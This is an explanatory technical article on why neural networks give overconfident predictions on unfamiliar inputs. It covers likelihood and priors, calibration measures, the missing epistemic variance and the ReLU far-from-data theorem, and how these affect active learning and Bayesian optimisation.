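# Overconfident neural network predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and their effect on active learning and Bayesian optimisation

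## What do a network's probabilities mean, and how do learning loops use them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match known examples. Many networks also attach a measure of certainty to each prediction. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and a network that predicts a quantity can give an error bar. These measures are usually less reliable on inputs unlike the training examples, where a network can give a wrong prediction with near certainty, a problem called overconfidence. This matters wherever people act on predictions, and especially in active learning and Bayesian optimisation, which use a model's uncertainty to choose which data to label or which design to test next.

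In materials chemistry, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained networks on a database without any fluorine compounds. On fluorine compounds, the average error in predicted energy was about thirty times larger than on familiar materials. The error bars were also wider, which gave some warning, but they were still too short to reach the true values. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, warns that such models can "fail silently", making confident but wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Older methods can be slow, but they compute a compound's properties from physical laws that hold for every compound. A trained network has only its examples, which cover a tiny part of the compounds that could exist.

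### Likelihood, priors and the loss function

What a network's probabilities mean depends on how training produces them. A network with weights $w$ gives each possible outcome $y$ for an input $x$ a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$. Take the probabilities it gives to the outcomes that really occurred, multiply them over all $n$ training examples, and the product is the likelihood of those weights:

$$L(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

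Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that maximise this product and so make the observed data most probable.

Maximum likelihood makes no allowance for having little data. Suppose the only data are a single trial, which succeeded, and the only unknown is the long-run success rate $\nu$. The likelihood is $\nu$, which is largest at $\nu = 1$, so maximum likelihood predicts that every future trial will succeed. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, use this case to show how an estimate that works well with plenty of data becomes extreme with very little.

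In practice, software minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum and has its minimum at the same weights. The two standard loss functions (the penalties that training tries to reduce) are both negative log-likelihoods. For a classifier, the loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. This is the cross-entropy loss. For regression, meaning the prediction of a number, suppose that each outcome equals the network's output $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The loss on one example is then

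$$-\log p(y \mid x, w) = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term does not depend on the weights, so minimising the whole expression is the same as minimising squared error. *Discovering uncertainty* (2025) derives this equivalence for neural networks, but the idea predates them. In 1809, Carl Friedrich Gauss asked which distribution of measurement errors would make the least-squares fit the most probable one, and found that it was the Gaussian, according to *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

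Maximum a posteriori estimation, or MAP, adds a prior: a probability distribution $p(w)$ that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of the weights given the data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

MAP chooses the weights at the posterior's peak. In the single-trial example, a prior proportional to $\nu(1-\nu)$, which favours rates near one half, gives a posterior proportional to $\nu^2(1-\nu)$. This posterior peaks at $\nu = 2/3$, a much less extreme estimate than $\nu = 1$.

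For networks the usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance $\tau^2$, for every weight. Its negative logarithm is $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\tau^2$ plus a constant, so the quantity to minimise in regression becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The added term is weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* derives it from the Gaussian prior for a linear model, and *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) does the same for classifiers with a cross-entropy loss. Training with weight decay is therefore MAP estimation.

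Maximum likelihood and MAP both produce a point estimate, one set of weights that the network then uses as if it were known to be right. Neither method records how many other sets of weights would have fitted the data about as well.

### How networks output probabilities and error bars

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

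$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

where $o_j$ is the logit for class $j$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through an image classifier with the classes cat, chicken and dog. Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, here 69% for chicken. If the picture does show a chicken, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$; if it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.30. Training thus punishes confident mistakes heavily, but only on examples in the training set.

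Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. If the logit for chicken is 1.2 higher than the logit for cat, chicken is always about 3.3 times as probable. The probabilities also always sum to one over the listed classes, so this classifier will divide the full 100% among cat, chicken and dog even when given a photograph of a horse.

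A regression network trained on squared error outputs a single number with no error bar at all. One way to get an error bar is to give the network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and to train both by maximum likelihood. *Discovering uncertainty* uses this design, under the name Gaussian neural network. Up to a constant, the loss on each example is

$$\frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

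A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term in the loss, so over a group of similar examples the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. The variance therefore reflects actual errors where there are training examples, but elsewhere the network extrapolates it, just as it does the mean.

Another common method, called a deep ensemble, is to train several networks from different random starts and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. The short error bars on fluorine compounds came from a deep ensemble. A small spread shows only that the networks agree. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, compare this to darts, where a tight cluster is precise but can still be far from the bullseye.

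### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. Checking it takes more than one prediction, because an 80% probability for "chicken" may have been reasonable even if the animal turns out to be a dog. If a classifier is 80% confident in each of ten answers and eight are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, though with ten cases some of that gap could be luck. In a calibrated regression model, about 90% of the true values should fall inside the 90% error bars.

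A network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, so in practice researchers sort a test set's predictions into bins, say 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

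Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a network makes ten predictions with 80% confidence and gets five right, then makes ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

A low expected calibration error doesn't guarantee that a network's probabilities are useful, or that they can be trusted on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has almost no calibration error, but it can't tell inputs apart. The error is also an average over the test set, so it mostly reflects the most common kinds of input. If a network is perfectly calibrated on 990 familiar test inputs and gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence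 on each of ten unfamiliar ones, its expected calibration error is about 0.01, which most people would call excellent. Grefsrud and colleagues criticise other calibration scores computed over a whole test set for a similar reason, and argue for discussing calibration near the data separately from predictions away from it.

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the chicken picture's probabilities change from 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 to roughly 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. To choose $T$, one freezes the trained network and minimises the cross-entropy on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training.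 This is quick and reliable because $T$ is the only number to fit and the only local minimum is the global one. But the same $T$ applies to every input, and the held-out examples used to choose it normally come from the same source as the training data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs

A probability near one half can arise for different reasons. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry clothing photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The best possible classifier would output exactly those numbers, and more training photographs would not change them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome and remains even if the right model is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it.

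A one-dimensional example in the teaching notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* shows the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In one stretch of the input line, examples of two classes overlap, while another stretch, from −2 to 2, has no examples. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric, because data are plentiful there but the classes are mixed. In the gap, many different curves fit the known examples equally well but give different predictions, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A single network represents only one of those curves, and its softmax output in the gap is whatever that curve gives, which may well be 99%.

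Inputs in such gaps are one kind of out-of-distribution input. An input is out of distribution if it is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and in distribution if it is drawn from the same one. Grefsrud and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of how much training data lies nearby, which is often more useful because human categories are a poor guide to what is unfamiliar to a model. An input can be out of distribution even if the training data includes its category. For example, Kurniawan and colleagues trained models of carbon on graphene sheets stretched or compressed by up to 3%, so the same graphene under a much larger strain is out of distribution for those models.

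Models can also predict well on inputs that seem unfamiliar. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed one chemical element at a time from a large database, trained models on the rest, and tested them on compounds of the missing element. Their best network explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) in 85% of these tests. The elements with poor results were mostly nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The test compounds in the easy cases mostly had input features in regions that the training data covered well, while those in the hard cases mostly did not. So the presence of a new element is a weak sign that a compound is unfamiliar to the model, and the fluorine compounds are a hard case even among compounds with new elements.

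### Two loops that choose their own data

In ordinary supervised learning someone hands the model a fixed dataset. In active learning the model's own output helps decide which examples to label, with the aim of reaching a good model with as few labels as possible. The usual version starts from a pool of unlabelled candidates and runs like this:

1. Fit a model to a small labelled set.
2. Score every candidate in the pool with an acquisition function, a rule that turns the model's predictions into a priority. The commonest rule is to prefer the candidates with the most uncertain predictions.
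3. Label the top-scoring candidates, by running an experiment or a simulation or by asking a person.
4. Add the new examples to the labelled set, refit the model, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The kind of uncertainty used in step 2 matters, because another label for the blurry shirt teaches the model almost nothing, however close its prediction is to one half. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) therefore proposed ranking candidates by epistemic uncertainty alone, and *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes this as a frequent aim of active learning strategies. The natural baseline for any such rule is random choice, since uncertainty estimates that don't lead to better results than random choice aren't helping the loop.

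Bayesian optimisation instead looks for the best input, such as the strongest alloy or the most active drug molecule, and doesn't need an accurate model of the mediocre ones. Each test is expensive, so a model that is quick to evaluate, called the surrogate, stands in for the experiment. Each round fits the surrogate to the results so far, searches for the candidate with the highest acquisition score, runs the real test on it, and adds the result to the data. The score typically rises with both the predicted value and the width of the error bar, so a candidate can be chosen because it looks good or because little is known about it. The traditional surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose error bars widen with distance from the data under standard settings. The goal can also be a particular value instead of a maximum. *Robust Bayesian Target Value Optimization*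 (2023), for example, pairs a Gaussian process with an acquisition function designed to hit a target.

Active learning and Bayesian optimisation both push the model, by design, towards inputs unlike its training data. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest where examples are scarce, so an active learning rule that seeks it out will keep selecting the least familiar candidates. Bayesian optimisation also favours candidates with wide error bars, and its goal leads in the same direction, because a design much better than any tested so far, if one exists, probably differs from them. In materials discovery, for example, the alloys that researchers hope to find are often out of distribution for the models that guide the search, as *Uncertainty-aware phase fraction prediction and active-learning-guided out-of-domain discovery* (2026) points out for heat-resistant alloys of several metals.

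The loops therefore rely on a model's uncertainty just where a held-out test set gives the least evidence about it. If the error bar on an unfamiliar candidate is too narrow, active learning will pass over an example that the model needed. In Bayesian optimisation, the same error can rule out a good design for the rest of the search if the predicted value is too low, or lead to an expensive test of a bad design if it is too high.

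## Why does a single fitted network understate its uncertainty?

A single fitted network understates its uncertainty mainly because its predictions do not account for possible error in the fitted weights. Other weights that fit the data about as well may give a different prediction for a new input, and a point estimate ignores these alternatives.

### The missing variance

Write $\hat{w}$ for the fitted weights. A network trained by maximum likelihood or MAP outputs the plug-in prediction $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$. The posterior predictive instead averages over all weights, each weighted by its probability given the data $D$:

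$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

When the outcome is a number, the law of total variance splits the variance of this averaged prediction into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The noise term is the aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the plausible weights. The disagreement term is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the predicted mean varies across those weights. A plug-in prediction uses only one set of weights, so its disagreement term is zero. The term it leaves out is a variance and can't be negative, so even with the noise exactly right, the plug-in error bar is never too wide and is usually too narrow.

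The same thing happens with probabilities. With a flat prior on the success rate $\nu$, the point estimate after the single successful trial is still $\nu = 1$, but Grefsrud and colleagues show that averaging over the posterior gives a success probability of 2/3.

In a two-class classifier with one class's logit fixed at zero, the softmax becomes the logistic function of the other logit, $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Suppose the fitted logit for some input is 2, which gives a probability of 88%, but logits of 0 and 4 are equally plausible. Those give 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. The average is below 88% because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1, so raising the logit adds less probability than lowering it takes away. Whenever the plausible logits spread symmetrically around the fitted one, averaging gives a less confident prediction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being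 Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that ignoring the uncertainty in the weights is the primary cause of overconfidence far from the training data.

### A line through three points

For a straight-line fit, we can calculate the missing term exactly. Suppose $y = a + bx$ plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation of 0.1, and we measure $y$ once at each of $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$. With a flat prior, which favours no line over any other, maximum likelihood and MAP both give the ordinary least-squares line.

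The posterior variance of the height $a$ is $0.1^2/3$, because three measurements contribute to it. The posterior variance of the slope $b$ is $0.1^2/2$, where the 2 is the sum of the squared $x$ values. Since the measurements are centred on zero, the errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent, and the line's height at $x$ has variance $0.1^2(1/3 + x^2/2)$. Adding the noise of a new measurement gives the full error bar:

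$$0.1\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{x^2}{2}}$$

The plug-in error bar is 0.1 everywhere, while the full error bar is about 0.12 at $x = 0$, 0.14 at $x = 1$ and 0.72 at $x = 10$. Near the measurements, the difference is small enough that it could easily go undetected with a modest test set. At $x = 10$, the plug-in interval that is supposed to contain 95% of new measurements would contain only about 22%.

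So far the noise level was known. If it isn't, maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance as the average squared distance between the measurements and the fitted line. This estimate is too small on average, because fitting moves the line towards the noisy measurements. With two adjustable numbers and three measurements, the squared distances add up to $(3 - 2) \times 0.1^2$ on average, and dividing by three gives a variance of 0.0033 instead of the true 0.01. With that estimate, the plug-in error bar would be 0.058, about a twelfth of what it should be at $x = 10$.

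For a linear model with $k$ coefficients and $n$ measurements, the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is on average $1 - k/n$ times the true value. This bias is negligible for two coefficients and thousands of measurements. But when a network is flexible enough to fit every training outcome exactly, maximum likelihood pushes its estimated noise towards zero.

The full error bar of 0.72 may also be far too short if the true relationship bends somewhere beyond $x = 1$, because the bar accounts only for disagreement among straight lines.

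### Weights that grow without limit

Classifiers can fail more severely than the line fit, because for some training sets maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Suppose a linear classifier has logit $w \cdot x$ and the training data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every logit, so each correct answer becomes more probable and the loss falls. An example with a logit of 2 in favour of the right class has a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the weights changes these to 98% and 0.018, and multiplying the original weights by five gives 99.995% and 0.00005. Scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the confidence grows for as long as training continues.

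Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that lower the loss. After $t$ steps the weights are approximately

$$w(t) \approx \bar{w} \log t$$

where $\bar{w}$ is a fixed vector that points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The direction of the weights decides which class wins, and their length decides how confident the classifier is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period in which the length keeps increasing while the direction slowly rotates. Most of what changes late in training is therefore the confidence.

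This has an odd effect on held-out data. If an example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, its loss grows in proportion to $\log t$, even while the overall error rate improves. Soudry and colleagues trained an image-recognition network without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the following (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

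| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network's answers became more accurate while its probabilities became worse. If nearly all of the final validation loss came from the 8.9% of answers that were wrong, each would contribute about 13 on average, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the correct class. The proof covers linear classifiers, and deeper networks only if a single layer is trained under restrictive conditions. The table illustrates the same pattern for ordinary networks, but the theorem does not imply it.

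### What a prior changes

With MAP, the weights stay finite. The weight decay penalty grows with the square of the weights' length, while the benefit of making them longer shrinks towards zero, so beyond some length, further growth raises the total loss.

The smallest possible example has one weight $w$, a logit of $wx$, and two training examples: $x = 1$ in class A and $x = -1$ in class B. Maximum likelihood sends $w$ to infinity. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, MAP minimises

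$$2\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \frac{w^2}{2}$$

The minimum is at $w \approx 0.67$, which gives class A a probability of 66% at $x = 1$. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, the minimum moves to $w \approx 3.9$ and the probability rises to 98%. The confidence after two examples therefore depends heavily on the choice of weight decay.

MAP still uses one set of weights. With the narrower prior, averaging over the posterior gives 65% at $x = 1$, almost the same as MAP's 66%. At $x = 10$, however, MAP gives 99.9% and the average gives 79%. The MAP prediction doesn't account for the roughly 20% chance, after only two examples, that $w$ is negative, which would make class B the better guess at $x = 10$.

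Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, compared point estimates with the exact posterior average for linear classifiers with many weights. With ten examples per weight and moderate noise, the point estimate without weight decay had an error rate of 17.4%, against 17.3% for the posterior average. Despite their similar accuracy, the point estimate was overconfident, while the posterior average was perfectly calibrated, as it must be when the assumed noise and prior are correct.

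Increasing the weight decay in this setting reduced the overconfidence and eventually caused underconfidence, so some intermediate strength gives good average calibration. But this doesn't necessarily improve the individual probabilities. When Clarté and colleagues chose the strength that minimised the validation loss instead of the error rate, calibration usually improved, but the posterior average varied more among inputs to which the point estimate assigned the same confidence, even though some deserved more confidence than others.

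### Overconfidence with more data than weights

Results on logistic regression, the linear two-class classifier used above, show that a model can be overconfident without being overparametrised. Overparametrisation is a common explanation of overconfidence because modern networks have enough weights to memorise their training sets, and it does make overconfidence worse.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features each, or five examples per coefficient. They generated the labels from a logistic model, so the classifier had exactly the right form. Maximum likelihood still gave coefficients about 1.5 times too large on average. With ten examples per coefficient, the factor was 1.17. Textbook advice is that five or ten examples per coefficient is reasonably safe.

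Multiplying the logit by 1.5 turns a true probability of 88% into 95%. The coefficient estimates also varied more than the standard formula predicts. For features with no real effect, their standard deviation was about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the formula. The inflation of the coefficients is a milder version of what happens on separable data. With many coefficients, the fit can use chance patterns to separate the training examples better than the true coefficients do, and better separation favours larger weights. If the labels are coin flips, large datasets become perfectly separable once there is more than one feature for every two examples. With real signal, this happens at lower ratios of features to examples.

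More data reduces overconfidence only gradually, as Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. When the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large, with a small fixed ratio $d/n$, logistic regression without weight decay is overconfident at every stated probability between 50% and 100%, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. Their simulations used 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, and the classifier was overconfident throughout. A classifier they fitted to 25,000 real CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 features each, was also overconfident.

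The proof gives a formula for how often the outcome occurs when the classifier outputs a probability $p$. For Gaussian inputs, with true weights $w_\star$ at an angle $\theta$ to the fitted weights $\hat{w}$, the actual frequency is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[s\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta \; s^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. If the fitted weights are too long, the fraction is below 1 and the true logit is smaller than the stated one. But the angle matters even when the length is right. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and $\cos\theta = 0.9$. When the classifier outputs 88%, the actual frequency is then about 85%. Some of what determines the outcome lies in directions that the fitted weights miss, and the classifier's output makes no allowance for this.

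In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) used this to correct the predicted probabilities. They estimate the angle from the data, rescale the logit, add Gaussian noise to it and average the resulting probabilities. The worse the alignment, the more noise they add. The averaged probabilities are provably calibrated for new inputs from the same distribution. But the amount of noise is the same for every input, so the correction doesn't grow with distance from the data, unlike the full error bar of the line fit.

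The overconfidence result has exceptions. Bai and colleagues note that weight decay generally reduces the error, and they constructed an alternative to the logistic function for which the fit is slightly underconfident, though in their simulations this happened only for predicted probabilities between 50% and 51%. In classical theory, where the number of features is fixed and the amount of data keeps growing, the fit is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. The theorems are also about linear models, so they show that overconfidence doesn't require a huge network, but not how overconfident any particular network will be.

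### Doesn't the loss function already reward honest probabilities?

There is a serious objection to all of this. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. If an outcome occurs with frequency $q$ and the network gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$. Exaggeration is costly on average, so minimising this loss should produce calibrated probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this argument for language models, with the condition that the training data represent the task.

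The argument holds for the expected loss, but training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples. Most inputs in that set occur once, with one label. The loss on such an example is lowest when the network gives the observed label a probability of 100%, even if half of all similar inputs have a different label. A flexible network can reach that minimum on every example at once. The two losses become interchangeable only when there is too much data for the network to fit individual labels.

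A model of the wrong form can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, where they overlap, the true probability of each class is 50%, and outside that range one class is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest loss gives the second class about 75% at $x = 0.75$, where the true probability is 50%, and about 86% at $x = 1.25$, where it is 100%. A constant output of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

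Błasiok and colleagues also point out that a classifier is calibrated only if no adjustment of its outputs would lower the expected loss. If answers given with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time, for example, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the loss. A deep network can easily learn such an adjustment during training, so they expect networks to be calibrated when the training loss stays close to the expected loss. The two losses weren't close for older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, but they roughly match for models trained on a huge dataset about once.

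Evidence from language models mostly supports this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on question answering. It sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration broke down after reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and also when the models wrote out their reasoning first. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and notes that later training can move models away from the cross-entropy objective.

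Overconfidence can also return even when the training objective stays the same. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that miscalibration remains widespread when training passes over the same data many times, as it does in most fine-tuning of large models. They split the cross-entropy loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well the model tells the classes apart. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss was a compromise between them.

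Given enough data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood can produce good calibration, but this is guaranteed only on the training distribution. Inputs that the distribution never produces contribute nothing to the expected loss, so two networks that agree on all familiar inputs have the same expected loss even if one outputs 50% everywhere else and the other outputs 99.99%.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In the line example, taking 1,000 measurements at each of the three positions would reduce the full error bar at $x = 10$ from 0.72 to about 0.10, nearly the plug-in value. But this works only because we assume the relationship is a straight line, which lets measurements near zero determine the value at 10. A flexible network isn't limited to straight lines, and it can fit countless functions that agree between −1 and 1 but differ at 10. Which of them training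 produces depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.

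## Why can confidence rise far from the training data?

Far from the data, a network's predictions depend heavily on its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each hidden unit. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

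### A ReLU network consists of linear pieces

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. For a given input, a unit is either on, so that it passes its sum along, or off, so that it outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, nothing nonlinear remains. Every layer multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, and a chain of such steps reduces to a single one. For all inputs with the same on/off pattern, the logits are therefore

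$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row for each class. A function of this form is called affine, and the whole network is piecewise affine.

A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so it has finitely many regions. The regions have flat sides, because a unit switches on or off where an affine function crosses zero. They are also convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

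With one input and two hidden units, for example, a network could compute

$$g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 1.5\max(0, x - 1)$$

This function has a slope of 0 below $x = 0$, a slope of 2 between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0.5 everywhere above 1. It reaches 2 at $x = 1$ and 6.5 at $x = 10$. Hein and colleagues note that convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling also give piecewise affine functions, so the argument applies to many image classifiers.

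Training sets the positions of the bends, and placing them where there are no examples does not reduce the training error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve $x^2$ with networks of twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve bends. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052 but raised the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places inside the training range.

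### Why the confidence approaches 1

Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through $x$. The proof follows this ray outwards:

1. **The ray ends in one region.** Since the regions are convex, the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in the same one forever.
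2. **Each logit is then linear in distance.** The logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class.
3. **The gap between the top two grows.** Let $k$ be the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $j$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$. The first term grows without limit and the second is fixed, so class $k$ eventually wins, even if another class was ahead near the data.
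4. **The softmax turns the growing gaps into certainty.** The probability of class $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x - (a_k - a_j)}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

Step 3 requires one slope to be strictly the largest, so the theorem assumes that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. Two different rows can still give the same slope, but only for directions $x$ that lie on a certain plane, so the result holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The output can be constant where every unit in a layer is off, as in the small example above for $x$ below zero.

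Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero. The confidence then rises as follows, with and without temperature scaling:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

Temperature scaling divides the gap by $T$, so with $T = 2$ the classifier reaches each level of confidence at twice the distance. No fixed temperature changes the limit that confidence approaches. Hein and colleagues point out that refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since confidence on these inputs is high.

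The proof doesn't use the training data or the labels, so it would also hold for a network with random weights. Training does affect how far from the data the predictions become nearly certain. Weight growth late in training shortens this distance, while weight decay lengthens it. A confident prediction far from the data can be correct if the pattern in the data continues in that direction, but the network will be just as confident if the pattern doesn't continue.

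### Networks that measure distance

The result depends on the architecture, and Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks. These score an input by how close it is to each training example $x_i$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} c_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training example, the exponentials and the logits are all close to zero, so the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

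The theorem also says how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, $K$ the number of classes, and $C$ the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{C}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 100$, all the probabilities lie between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. Coefficients ten times as large would increase this distance only to about 3.0. In a ReLU network, by contrast, larger weights make the classifier more confident at every large distance.

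### Scaling noise images

Hein and colleagues measured how far away an input has to be before the confidence is extreme, which the theorem leaves open. They generated images of random noise and multiplied each one by the smallest factor, at least 1, that made a trained classifier 99.9% confident. They did this 10,000 times for each of four classifiers, each trained with weight decay on one of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

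| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 28.1 |
| Confidence above 95% after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

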